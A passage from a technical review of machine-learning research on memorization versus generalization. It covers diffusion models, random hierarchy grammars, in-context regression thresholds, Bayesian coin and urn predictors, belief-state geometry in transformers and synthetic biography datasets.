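Here *p* is the true distribution of images, *f* is the trained denoiser, *f*\* is the best possible denoiser, and MSE is the mean squared error at noise level σ. A denoiser that matches *f*\* at every noise level gives the true distribution. For photographs *f*\* is unknown, so the researchers can judge the bias only indirectly, such as by how realistic the faces look. They also trained networks on artificial images for which they roughly knew the best denoiser. The networks came close to the optimum on one class of these images, but on another they kept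 components that the best denoiser would remove.

### Why memorization takes longer with more data

In the photograph experiments, agreement seems to depend on the size of the sample. Favero and colleagues found that it also depends on the length of training. They trained two networks on separate sets of 2,048 CelebA photographs and compared the generated images throughout training. At first the networks generated nearly identical images from the same noise. Later they diverged, and each network's images increasingly resembled its own training photographs. Networks trained on small samples can therefore agree if training stops early enough.

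To explain the timing, Favero and colleagues split what the network learns into two parts. The score is the direction in which a noisy image *y* must move to become more likely. It is closely related to denoising, since

score(*y*) = (best estimate of the original − *y*)/σ².

The best estimate depends on whether the original could be any image from the distribution or only one from the training sample. If only the training images are possible, the best estimate for a slightly noisy training image is the training image itself. Favero and colleagues therefore write the score for the sample as

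*g* = *ḡ* + *ξ*,

where *ḡ* is the population score, which depends only on the data distribution, and *ξ* is a residual specific to the sample. Close to each training image, the residual points mainly towards that image. A network that learns only *ḡ* can generate new images, while one that learns *g* completely can only reproduce its training set.

They then analyse kernel regression, a simplified model of training with exact solutions. In this model the target breaks up into independent patterns, and after training time τ the remaining error in each pattern is proportional to e^(−λτ). A pattern with a large λ is learned quickly, in a time of about 1/λ. For the patterns that make up the population score, λ hardly depends on the number of training examples *P*. For a pattern around one training example, λ is proportional to 1/*P*, because each example contributes only 1/*P* of the training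 loss. The time needed for memorization is therefore at least proportional to

*P*/σ^ν,

where ν is a constant that depends on the kernel. If memorization of 1,000 examples began after 10,000 steps, for example, memorization of 4,000 would begin after about 40,000.

The derivation covers a simplified learner, but large networks followed the same law. Favero and colleagues trained image models with about half a billion weights on 2,048 to 16,384 photographs, and the time at which copying began grew roughly in proportion to the number of photographs, *P*. A line fitted to sets of up to 2,048 photographs predicted the time for 16,384 with an error of 12 percent. A text model trained on 64 to 1,024 passages gave the same result.

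Memorization seems to depend more on the number of updates to the weights than on how often the network sees each example. In tests on small networks, the number of steps before memorization hardly changed when every step used all the examples instead of a small batch.

### Two samples from one grammar

Favero and colleagues repeated the separate-sample experiment in the random hierarchy model, where they could check the outputs against the rules. Their grammar had *v* = 16, *m* = 3, *L* = 5 and *s* = 2, and can produce 16 × 3³¹, or about 10¹⁶, strings of 32 symbols. They trained two networks on separate sets of *P* = 1,024 strings. A network of this design has about 0.7 billion weights, more than enough to memorize that many strings.

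Earlier work by the same group found that a network needs about *v* × *m*^(*l*+1) strings to learn the rules at level *l*. For this grammar, the formula gives the following amounts.

| Level of rules | Visible symbols under one rule | Strings needed (about) | Are 1,024 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 144 | Yes |
| 2 | 4 | 432 | Yes |
| 3 | 8 | 1,296 | Not quite |
| 4 | 16 | 3,888 | No |
| 5 | 32 | 11,664 | No |

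The upper levels need more data because the network must infer the hidden symbols from correlations. In the small grammar, the pairs xy and zz both come from D. When either opens a string, the next pair comes from D or E, never from F. A learner can use this pattern to discover that xy and zz are synonyms. Higher in the tree, more layers of synonyms separate the hidden symbols from the visible ones. This weakens the correlations, so the learner needs more strings to distinguish them from chance.

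The data requirement still grows slowly compared with the number of possible strings. A sixth level would double the length of the strings and triple the data needed to learn all the rules, while the number of possible strings would rise from about 10¹⁶ to about 2 × 10³¹. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) describes the data requirement as polynomial in string length.

The results match the table. In a network trained on 1,024 strings, errors fell at level 1 and then at level 2 before the network began to copy its training strings. Errors at levels 4 and 5 became small only when the copying began.

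Favero and colleagues compared the two networks trained on separate samples by giving them the same corrupted versions of 1,024 test strings. They calculated the Hellinger distance between the networks' probabilities at each position and took the average. The average distance stayed stable until memorization began and then jumped. They conclude that both networks learned very similar functions before memorizing.

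Agreement at the very start of training means little, because networks that have learned nothing may both give every symbol about the same probability. Agreement is informative after the networks have learned the lower rules and before they start copying.

### Agreement on an incomplete grammar

During that period, the networks agreed while breaking the rules at levels 4 and 5. Favero and colleagues report the errors at each level for only one network. The two networks they compared almost certainly both broke the upper rules, because they had the same architecture and grammar, and each was trained on far fewer strings than level 4 requires.

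In the small grammar, suppose two learners have learned only the lower rules and must predict the last letter, which follows yzx. Under those rules x can begin xx or xy, so each learner gives x and y a probability of 1/2 each. The Hellinger distance between their predictions is 0. The upper rules make x certain, so each prediction is at a distance of 0.54 from the correct answer. Training on fresh samples of the same size would produce more learners with the same error.

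In terms of the variance decomposition, the sampling variance is small and the bias is large. Training on separate samples rules out sampling quirks as the reason the networks agree, but it does not show that they have learned the true grammar.

When the networks begin to memorize, their outputs obey more of the upper rules and a larger share of them are valid, because the strings they copy are all valid. But the two networks agree less with each other, and neither has learned the upper rules. To distinguish memorizing from learning the rules, the experimenter has to count copies of training strings as well as invalid strings.

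Two networks trained on the same 1,024 strings would probably behave differently, because both would copy those strings and their outputs could remain close after memorization. The gap between same-sample and separate-sample pairs should therefore widen once copying begins, which happens later with larger samples. An experimenter who compared the pairs only at the end of a long run might find a strong effect of sampling quirks that was almost absent halfway through.

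Training on a larger sample can show whether a shared error comes from too little data. Favero and colleagues trained networks on a shallower grammar with *v* = 16, *m* = 4, *L* = 3 and *s* = 2, for which the formula gives 4,096 strings. Networks trained on fewer strings produced valid outputs only when they copied training strings. With 4,096 or 16,384 strings, the share of invalid outputs fell below 15 percent before memorization began. The network trained on 16,384 strings also used all the rules about equally often and almost independently of one another, as the grammar does. This suggests that the errors at the upper levels of the deeper grammar probably came from the small sample, not from an architecture unable to learn such rules.

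The architecture may still have contributed to the agreement. The networks process symbols in groups of *s*, then groups of groups, so their structure mirrors the tree that generated the strings. Favero and colleagues expect any network that is deep and flexible enough to need a similar amount of data. Repeating the experiment with two networks that have no built-in grouping would show whether they also agree on the lower rules before they memorize.

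### Copying common pieces first

Memorization can begin gradually, although the split between a population score and a sample-specific residual suggests two clearly separate stages of training. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) made some rules more likely than others at one level of a random hierarchy model, so some pieces of strings were common and others rare. They trained networks on 20,000 of the grammar's 6.4 billion possible strings.

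The networks copied strings made of common pieces first, even when no string occurred twice in the training set. Before they copied whole strings, they also produced the common pieces too often. To detect this partial copying, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues compare the number of generated pieces that occur in the training set with the number expected by chance:

λ = (*N*_c − *N*_g *f*)/(*N*_g(1 − *f*)).

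In this formula, λ measures copying and is unrelated to the learning rate of a pattern in kernel regression. *N*_g is the number of valid pieces the network generated, *N*_c is the number of those that occur in the training set, and *f* is the fraction of all valid pieces of that kind in the training set. Suppose the training set contains 20 percent of the valid pieces, and 360 of 1,000 generated pieces occur in it. Fair sampling would give about 200, so λ = 160/800 = 0.2. A value of 0 means no excess copying, and 1 means every generated piece occurs in the training set.

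This finding complicates comparisons between networks trained on separate samples. A piece that is common because of the grammar's probabilities will be common in both samples. If both networks begin to overproduce it, they will make the same memorization error even though their samples share no strings. Only a comparison with the grammar's true probabilities would reveal the excess.

### Language models trained on richer grammars

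The random hierarchy model is much simpler than any human language. In *Transparency at the Source*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) built a more natural grammar using 500,000 automatically parsed sentences from books. A simple grammar may record that "dog" is a noun and "bark" is a verb without recording that dogs bark more often than cats. To capture some of these links between words, they split 96 grammatical categories into 718 narrower ones. The final grammar has 2.5 million rules and about 54,000 different words.

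The researchers generated 7.5 million sentences and trained small versions of well-known language models on them. Some models predicted the next word, and others predicted a hidden word from the words on both sides. The researchers then calculated the lowest possible perplexity, where perplexity is the exponential of the average training loss. For next-word prediction, they calculated a word's true probability by taking the probability that a sentence begins with the preceding words followed by that word, and dividing it by the probability that a sentence begins with the preceding words.

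| Model | Prediction task | Model's perplexity | Lowest possible | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Next word | 192.8 | 183.1 | 1.05 |
| OPT | Next word | 194.2 | 183.1 | 1.06 |
| BERT | Hidden word | 71.9 | 63.9 | 1.13 |
| RoBERTa | Hidden word | 71.8 | 63.9 | 1.12 |
| DeBERTa | Hidden word | 71.1 | 63.9 | 1.11 |

The logarithm of the ratio estimates the average KL divergence from the grammar to the model. It is about 0.05 for GPT-2 and 0.11 for DeBERTa. The next-word calculation was slow, so Jumelet and Zuidema used only 1,100 word probabilities, which makes those figures less certain. With natural text, they would have known the models' perplexities but not how much room for improvement remained.

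Models trained on the same task fell short of the optimum by similar amounts, but they may have made different mistakes. For example, GPT-2 might overestimate a word's probability where OPT underestimates it. The average product of their errors would show whether they usually err in the same direction.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, instead made their grammars difficult through local ambiguity. The hardest grammars use only three visible symbols and produce strings of up to 729 symbols. A short stretch of such a string has many possible derivations, so a reader must consider much of the string to find the right one. They trained several versions of GPT-2 on large numbers of strings. Given the first 50 symbols of a new string, the models usually completed it without breaking any of the rules.

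The models also came close to the true probabilities, though how close depended on the architecture. On the hardest grammar, the standard GPT-2 design had an average KL divergence of 0.00455. A version that represents the distance between symbols, instead of their absolute positions, reduced this to 0.00043. Even a crude version that gave fixed, equal weights to earlier symbols did better than the standard design, at 0.00112.

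Allen-Zhu and Li found differences between the model designs by training linear probes to identify the hidden symbols above each visible one in the derivation tree. The models included DeBERTa, which learns by predicting masked words, and an untrained GPT-2. The table gives the probes' accuracy on the hardest grammar.

| Model | Hidden symbols closest to the text | Hidden symbols closest to the root |
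|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-2 | 71.3% | 68.6% |
| Standard GPT-2 | 100% | 85.9% |
| GPT-2 with relative positions | 100% | 93.5% |
| DeBERTa | 100% | 77.5% |

All three trained models represent the lowest hidden symbols equally well, but they differ near the root, where DeBERTa does not do much better than the untrained network. A researcher who probed only the lowest level would conclude that the architectures had learned the same structure. In Favero and colleagues' experiments, too, the upper rules distinguish a network that has learned the grammar from one that has learned only its local patterns.

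### How closely grammars resemble natural text

Jumelet and Zuidema found that the word frequencies in their artificial sentences followed nearly the same curve as those in the original books. But the grammar lost some of what makes real text predictable. The same model designs did better when trained on the 500,000 original sentences, even though there were only one-fifteenth as many of them. DeBERTa's perplexity was 41.1 on the original sentences, compared with 71.1 on the artificial ones, and GPT-2's was 115.0, compared with 192.8.

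In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) trained two models with 17 million weights on artificial text and compared the mechanisms that formed inside them with those in OLMo-1B, a larger model trained on natural text. One artificial text came from a grammar that builds documents from sections, paragraphs and sentences. The grammar is not fully context-free, because each document has its own set of common words. The other text came from an n-gram process, in which each word depends only on a fixed number of preceding words.

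The researchers looked for three mechanisms. An induction head is a part of the network that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and uses the word that followed it to predict the next one. A function vector is a set of activations that summarizes a task shown in the context and can make the network perform that task in a different context. The Hydra effect occurs when later layers compensate for the removal of an earlier one.

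The model trained on the grammar developed induction heads, function vectors and the Hydra effect, while the n-gram model developed none of them. Induction heads appeared in the grammar model after about 6,000 training steps and grew similarly to those in OLMo-1B. The Hydra effect was stronger in the grammar model than in OLMo-1B. To save computation, Rohweder and colleagues did not measure function vectors in OLMo-1B, so the comparison with natural text covers only the other two mechanisms.

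They attribute the difference between the two small models to hierarchy, but word frequencies also vary between documents in the grammar's text and not in the n-gram text. A word that is common in one of the grammar's documents may be rare in the next, so a model can improve its predictions by tracking which words have already occurred. The n-gram process uses the same probabilities throughout the corpus, so it offers no such benefit. Either hierarchy or this variation between documents could encourage induction heads.

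A smaller experiment in the same paper controlled the data more tightly. Each sequence had 16 segments, each with its own hidden state. In the hierarchical version, another hidden state influenced the whole sequence. The flat version removed that state but kept the other statistics similar. Over ten pairs of training runs, induction heads and function vectors were much stronger in the hierarchical version. Later layers also compensated much more when a single attention head (one of several units that work in parallel within a layer) was removed. These results support a role for hidden structure shared across a sequence, but they do not show that the same cause operates in OLMo-1B.

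Grammars therefore seem realistic enough for studying how some mechanisms form, but their numerical thresholds probably do not carry over to natural data. In the random hierarchy model, a network learns one level of rules after another, while Favero and colleagues describe learning on natural data as smoother. The more general result, that models can agree on incomplete knowledge, has a counterpart in photographs. Before they memorized their training data, the two networks trained on separate sets of 2,048 faces generated nearly identical images. The local details in these images were coherent but did not always fit together into a consistent face.

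## Worlds where the best prediction can be calculated

An experimenter who knows the grammar can calculate the correct probabilities and measure how far a model's predictions are from them. Some simpler worlds also have a formula for the best prediction available to a model that knows only the tasks in its training data. By comparing two models' predictions with both of these, the experimenter can tell whether the models agree because they learned the general rule or because they trained on the same tasks.

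### Four coins

Imagine a world of coins in which a coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A model sees a few flips of one coin and predicts the next flip. The best prediction is an average over all possible coins, with more weight on the coins most likely to produce the observed flips. A coin with probability *p* of heads produces three heads in a row with probability *p*³, so after three heads the best prediction is

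∫ *p* · *p*³ d*p* / ∫ *p*³ d*p* = (1/5)/(1/4) = 0.80.

For any sequence of flips the answer is (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), which statisticians call Laplace's rule of succession.

Now suppose that every training sequence comes from one of four coins, whose probabilities of heads are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The best prediction for those sequences is an average over the four coins alone:

(0.1⁴ + 0.3⁴ + 0.5⁴ + 0.6⁴)/(0.1³ + 0.3³ + 0.5³ + 0.6³) = 0.2003/0.3690 = 0.54.

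Both calculations are Bayesian. They start from a prior, the probability of each possible coin before any flips, and update it with the observed flips. The first prior covers every coin in the world, and the second puts a quarter of the probability on each training coin. More flips of the same four coins would not move the second answer towards 0.80.

Two models could therefore agree on 0.54 simply because they were trained on the same four coins. The table adds a second set of training coins and a model that ignores the flips.

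| How the model predicts after three heads | Trained on 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 | Trained on 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Averages over its training coins | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Averages over all possible coins | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Ignores the flips | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Two models that use the same method always agree if they trained on the same coins. Training them on different coins is enough to detect the first method, because their predictions then differ by 0.19. Detecting the learner bias in the last row requires comparing the predictions with 0.80.

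The experimenter also has to choose test sequences on which the two formulas clearly differ. After three tails, the best prediction is 0.20 for the whole world and 0.22 for the first set of coins, so a model's answer would give little evidence of which formula it follows. The formulas also converge as the number of training coins grows. With 1,000 coins drawn at random, an average over the training coins would typically differ from the whole-world prediction of 0.80 after three heads by about 0.006.

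### Linear regression in context

A trained model can often pick up a new task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied it in a world where each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, *w*. The generator draws each number from a standard normal distribution. It then draws inputs *x*, also lists of eight numbers, and gives each one the target

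*y* = *w* · *x* + noise.

A transformer receives up to 16 input-target pairs in sequence and predicts each target from the examples before it. Raventós and colleagues drew a fixed set of tasks, ranging in size from a handful to about a million. For each training sequence, they picked one task from the set and generated new inputs and noise. The tasks therefore correspond to the four coins.

For a model that knows only the *M* training tasks, the best estimate of *w* is a weighted average of them:

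*ŵ* = Σᵢ *c*ᵢ*w*ᵢ / Σᵢ *c*ᵢ, with *c*ᵢ = exp[−Σⱼ (*y*ⱼ − *w*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ)²/(2σ²)].

The weight *c*ᵢ is large when task *i* fits the examples well, and σ² is the variance of the noise. Raventós and colleagues call this the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator. For the whole world of tasks, the best estimate is ridge regression:

*ŵ* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + σ²*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*y*,

where *X* has one row for each input seen so far, *y* lists their targets and *I* is the identity matrix. The training tasks do not appear in this formula.

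The two estimates are easy to compare when *w* is a single number. Let σ² be 0.25, the value in the main experiments, and suppose the model is given one example with *x* = 1 and *y* = 2. Ridge regression gives 2/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6, slightly below 2 because values of *w* near zero are more common. If the only training tasks were −1, 0.5 and 1, the discrete estimator would give 0.96, since it cannot exceed the largest training task.

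With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error matched the discrete estimator's. The transformer did well on its training tasks but much worse than ridge regression on new ones. As the number of training tasks increased further, it moved towards ridge regression much faster than the discrete estimator did.

Raventós and colleagues then trained on more sequences while keeping the tasks fixed. With up to 16,384 tasks, the extra training brought the transformer closer to the discrete estimator, as one would expect, because that estimator has the lowest possible training loss. With 32,768 tasks or more, it brought the transformer closer to ridge regression instead. They call the boundary a task-diversity threshold. It was in the same place whether they doubled the number of training steps or the number of sequences in each step.

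In eight dimensions, the discrete estimator is still much worse than ridge regression on new tasks at the threshold, so convergence of the two formulas, which occurs with 1,000 coins, does not explain the match above it. A blurred memory of the training tasks does not explain the match either. Raventós and colleagues replaced each remembered task with a cloud of similar ones, chose the best size for the cloud, and found that the transformer still did better than the resulting estimator.

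The threshold depends on the learner as well as the world. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the main transformer's threshold. When the tasks had 16 or 32 dimensions instead of eight, the threshold rose roughly in proportion.

Above the threshold, the transformer ends with a higher training loss than it could have reached, so something in the learner must favour the general solution. To test whether transformers tend towards ridge regression in any world, Raventós and colleagues drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. Ridge regression is no longer the best estimator there, and the transformers again learned the one that was. The learner therefore seems biased towards the rule that generates the tasks over the list of tasks, and in these worlds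 that bias leads it to the true rule.

### Predicting agreement between separate samples

The formulas predict how closely models trained on different tasks should agree. If two models are each within a root-mean-square distance of 0.1 of ridge regression, they can be at most 0.2 apart, whichever tasks they trained on. Below the threshold, each model should be close to the discrete estimator for its own tasks. The experimenter can calculate the distance between the two estimators before training, then check whether the models differ by that much.

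Raventós and colleagues came close to running this check. For each number of tasks, they trained four small transformers with the same initial weights, inputs and noise but different sets of tasks. They did the same with four transformers that received a new task in every sequence. They used these models to study the training loss and the weights, but did not compare the predictions of models trained on different tasks.

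They averaged the weights of each pair of finite-task and unlimited-task models and measured how much the merged model's loss exceeded the pair's average loss. The increase was small when the finite set had about 8,000 tasks or more and large when it had fewer. This suggests that training on any large set of tasks leads to a similar solution. But networks with different weights can make the same predictions, so this measure does not show how much training on smaller sets would make models disagree.

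### When models move between the two solutions

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tracked transformers between the two solutions in three worlds. One was linear regression and another was a classification task. The third extends the coin example to urns that hold balls of *m* colours, with every mixture of colours equally likely. After *n* draws, of which *n*ₖ were colour *k*, the best prediction for the whole world is

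(*n*ₖ + 1)/(*n* + *m*),

which gives 4/5 for two colours and three draws of the same colour. (The paper's appendix prints the denominator without the *m*.) Wurgaft and colleagues call this the generalizing predictor, and the average over the training urns the memorizing predictor. To place a trained model between them, they calculate

relative distance = ½ + [*d*(model, generalizing) − *d*(model, memorizing)] / [2 × *d*(generalizing, memorizing)],

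where *d* is the distance between two sets of predictions. The result is 0 for a generalizing model and 1 for a memorizing one. In the coin example, a model that gives heads a probability of 0.60 after three heads is a little over three quarters of the way to memorizing. The measure can mislead when a model matches neither predictor. A model that gives heads a probability of 1 would also score 0, although it is 0.20 away from the generalizing answer. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore report the absolute distances as well.

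One study trained transformers on 4 to 4,096 tasks. Models trained on few tasks memorized them, and models trained on many generalized. Models trained on an intermediate number first approached the generalizing predictor and later moved to the memorizing one. Networks trained on faces and grammars similarly begin to copy their training data late in training. Two models trained on different urns should therefore agree most closely partway through training.

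To explain the timing, Wurgaft and colleagues treat the trained model as a weighted average of the two predictors. The memorizing predictor has weight π, and the generalizing predictor has weight 1 − π, where

log[π/(1 − π)] = γ*N*^(1−α) Δ*L* − log 2 × (*K*_mem^β − *K*_gen^β).

*N* is the number of training steps, and Δ*L* is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training tasks. *K* is the complexity of each predictor, estimated by compressing its code and any data the code needs. The memorizing predictor must store every training task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favours generalizing. The first term grows with every step and eventually favours memorizing.

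The formula's only free parameters are α, β and γ. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them to 80 percent of the combinations of training length and number of tasks, then tested the formula on the rest. It fit both sets closely. For linear regression, the formula explained on average 97 percent of the variance in the transformers' predictions. Its weakest part is the complexity estimate. In three versions of the classification task, the formula worked well only after the researchers multiplied the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five.

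The formula implies that the time before a model switches to memorizing grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. In the urn world, Wurgaft and colleagues trained models for 100,000 steps with up to 128 urns, 2 million steps with 256 and 10 million with 512. The switch came later with more urns, as they expected, and even later than the formula predicts with the two largest sets. Networks with wider layers, and so greater capacity, memorized their particular tasks more readily.

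The two studies reach different conclusions about what happens above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues found that more training keeps bringing a transformer closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found the same with 256 and 512 regression tasks, but the distance to the memorizing predictor shrank faster, so the relative distance rose. They regard this as a refutation and expect every such model to memorize eventually, although the models in those cases had not switched to memorizing by the end of training. Agreement between two models trained on different tasks depends on the absolute distance to ridge regression, which was still falling.

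Wurgaft and colleagues trained their models on sets of tasks in which each larger set contained the smaller ones. This helps to isolate the effect of adding tasks, but it means that no two models were trained on entirely different tasks.

Diffusion models have a similar pair of formulas. In *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025) generate data from a mixture of normal distributions, for which the best denoiser is known exactly. The denoiser with the lowest training loss is instead an average of the training examples, weighted toward those closest to the noisy input, much like the discrete estimator for regression. They hypothesize that a model that can store only a limited number of examples will memorize if storing that many gives a lower training loss than the best denoiser for the mixture. In their experiments, this comparison predicted the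 model size at which memorization took over with very little error.

### Belief states

The coin and regression formulas specify a model's predictions but not its internal activations. For one kind of random process, theory also suggests what the activations should look like.

A hidden Markov model generates a string by moving between hidden states and producing a token at each move. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example that repeats a cycle of three tokens: a 0, a 1, and a random digit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The hidden state is the position in the cycle. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point has to work out the position from the digits.

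The belief state is the list of probabilities that the observer should assign to the hidden states. After each token *x*, Bayes' rule updates it:

new belief in *j* = Σᵢ belief in *i* × P(*x*, *j* | *i*) / total,

where P(*x*, *j* | *i*) is the probability that the process produces *x* and moves to state *j* when it is in state *i*. The total is the sum of the numerators over all *j*.

Suppose the first digit is 1. Before seeing it, the probability of starting on the fixed 1 was 1/3, and the probability of starting on a random digit that came out as 1 was 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the next digit is random with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3.

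| Digits seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is random | Chance that the next digit is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The best prediction for the next digit is the same after "1, 0" as after "0, 1", but the best prediction for the digit after that differs. A model that kept only its next-digit prediction would therefore lose information it needs one step later. Each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one hidden state. The points that an observer can reach form a shape called the belief-state geometry, which the experimenter can calculate without training a network.

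### Finding the predicted geometry in transformers

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on strings from a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. The belief states for Mess3 form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. The researchers fitted a linear probe to predict the belief state from the 64 activations in the final layer, and the probe's outputs reproduced the fractal.

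A flexible enough fit might produce the pattern from any set of activations, so they randomly shuffled the belief states among the inputs and refitted the probe. All the points then collapsed towards the centre of the triangle. The original pattern emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the probe on 20 percent of the inputs and tested it on the rest.

In Mess3, however, the belief state is a linear function of the next-token probabilities, so a linear probe cannot show which of the two the network represents. A second process produces two random digits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It avoids the problem because many of its 36 belief states give the same next-digit prediction.

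Shai and colleagues measured the distance between each pair of belief states in the network's representation. The true distances between belief states explained 95 percent of the variation in these measurements, while distances between next-digit predictions explained 31 percent. The network therefore kept distinctions that it did not need for predicting the next digit. The whole geometry appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers. Comparing only the final layers of two such networks could miss most of what they have in common.

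Comparing two networks with a geometry calculated in advance can help explain why they are similar, which comparing them only with each other cannot do. If both networks match the calculated geometry, and untrained or shuffled controls do not, the process that generated the training data explains that part of their similarity. The geometry is calculated from the probabilities of that process, not from a particular sample, so a quirk of one training set would appear as a departure from the predicted shape.

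Infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same strings with the same probabilities, so a match does not show that the networks recovered the one the experimenter wrote. Shai and colleagues expect networks to represent the belief states of a minimal one of these models. Perfect prediction does not require a linear representation, since one researcher built a transformer by hand that predicts the second process perfectly without representing its belief states linearly. Good prediction may require networks to hold the same information, but their training method or architecture must be part of the reason they store it in the same form.

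### Other architectures and large language models

Shai and colleagues argue that the geometry should not depend on the architecture. They cite a follow-up from a 2024 research hackathon, in which Keenan Pepper found the geometry in recurrent networks trained on the same processes. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) also describes the geometry as common to recurrent networks and transformers. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries a single state forward, while a transformer can look back at all earlier tokens, so a geometry common to both is unlikely to come from how either one processes a sequence. Shai and colleagues expect the same result for Mamba but did not test it.

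In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the geometry in six language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The language models had not been trained on the processes, so they had to learn each one from a prompt of 20,000 tokens from one of 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the belief states for every combination of language model and process, explaining between 83 and 99 percent of the variance at the best layer. Replacing the part of the activations that held the belief state with an unrelated belief state made the language models' predictions much worse, while replacing it with the correct one did little harm.

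The training data of these models overlap to an unknown extent, but Balcells and colleagues designed 30 of the 40 processes for the study, so those 30 are unlikely to appear in the training data. The models may share a general method of inference learned from similar text, but they must have learned the details of each new process from the prompt.

In this setting the prompt is the sample, and Balcells and colleagues used ten separate strings from each process as prompts. Probes gave similar results on a string not used for fitting, except for some versions of one family of processes. A single model therefore represents a process in much the same way whichever string it learns from. Because the weights were held fixed, this comparison does not show what would happen if two networks were trained on separate sets of strings.

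An experimenter could test that with small networks and short training sets. The frequencies in each set would differ slightly from those of the true process, so the experimenter could fit a hidden Markov model to each set and calculate a second geometry from it. A network that had learned the chance deviations in its sample should match its own training set's geometry better than the true one, just as a model that had learned only four coins would give 0.54 instead of 0.80.

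## Synthetic biographies

A model can learn the rules of a grammar or a random process from any large enough sample, but in a world of invented biographies, it can learn where a particular person works only from a text about that person.

### Inventing a population

The design comes from Allen-Zhu and Li, who invented 100,000 people with unique names. For each person, a program drew a birth date, one of 200 birth cities, one of 300 universities, one of 100 subjects of study and one of 263 employers, independently and at random. The sixth attribute, the city where the person works, is the location of the employer's headquarters. The program then wrote a six-sentence biography, choosing the wording of each sentence from about 50 templates.

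Because the draws are independent, a model that has learned the employers of 99,999 people has a 1 in 263 chance of guessing the employer of the 100,000th. The city of work is an exception, since a model can infer it from the employer.

An experimenter can write two sets of biographies about the same population, so that two models learn the same facts from different words. The experimenter can instead draw a new population for each model. The two models then form a separate-sample pair, because their populations have different people and facts but come from the same process.

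### Facts, formats and guesses

Suppose two models train on biographies of 2,000 people who work for 20 companies. In one biography, Ada Lindgren works for Harbour Mills, and both models answer "Harbour Mills" when asked where she works. They agree because they were trained on the same fact. A model trained on a population without Ada Lindgren would have no basis for that answer.

Both models will also answer with one of the 20 companies on the list, instead of a date. They could have learned this format and range from any large sample, so pairs trained on separate samples should agree on them too. They could also have learned large differences in frequency from any large sample. In Allen-Zhu and Li's list, 13.7 percent of the companies have their headquarters in New York, which makes New York the best guess for where an unknown person works. Models trained on different populations should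 both make that guess.

Suppose the experimenter asks about Tomas Okafor, whom no biography describes. If all 20 employers are equally likely, no guess is better than another. If two models keep giving the same answers about such people, they must share a sampling quirk or a learner bias, because there is no true answer for them to find.

### Storing a fact and retrieving it

A model that can complete a sentence from its training text may still fail to answer a question about the same fact. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a GPT-2 network on the biographies and then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people. They tested it on questions about the other half, whose biographies were also in its training data.

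| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, with different wording | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wording and orders | 96.6% |

The network trained on one biography per person had memorized the text almost perfectly. Yet a probe could identify a person's employer only about 2 percent of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100 percent. The network had linked the employer to the preceding details, such as the birth date and university, instead of to the person's name. With five varied biographies per person, the probe was almost always correct even before the text had given any of the six attributes.

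Two models trained on the same biographies, one per person, could therefore complete every sentence identically and both fail the questions. An experimenter testing whether models share knowledge of a fact has to ask for it in words the training text did not use.

A model's accuracy on one group of people also depends on texts about others. Allen-Zhu and Li took a population with one biography per person and added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each. Accuracy on the original population rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent, although the celebrities' biographies contained no facts about it. The network seems to have learned from the celebrities' biographies to attach facts to names. The training task also affects accuracy. A network trained to fill in masked words learned to answer questions about birth dates and subjects of study but did poorly on the other attributes, however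 varied the biographies were.

### How many facts fit in a network

Random attributes make it possible to calculate how much information a model has stored. The five independent attributes have

(12 × 28 × 200) × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 ≈ 10¹⁴

possible combinations, so describing one person takes log₂ 10¹⁴, or about 47 bits. The attributes of 100,000 people take about 4.7 million bits. A full count would add the information in the names.

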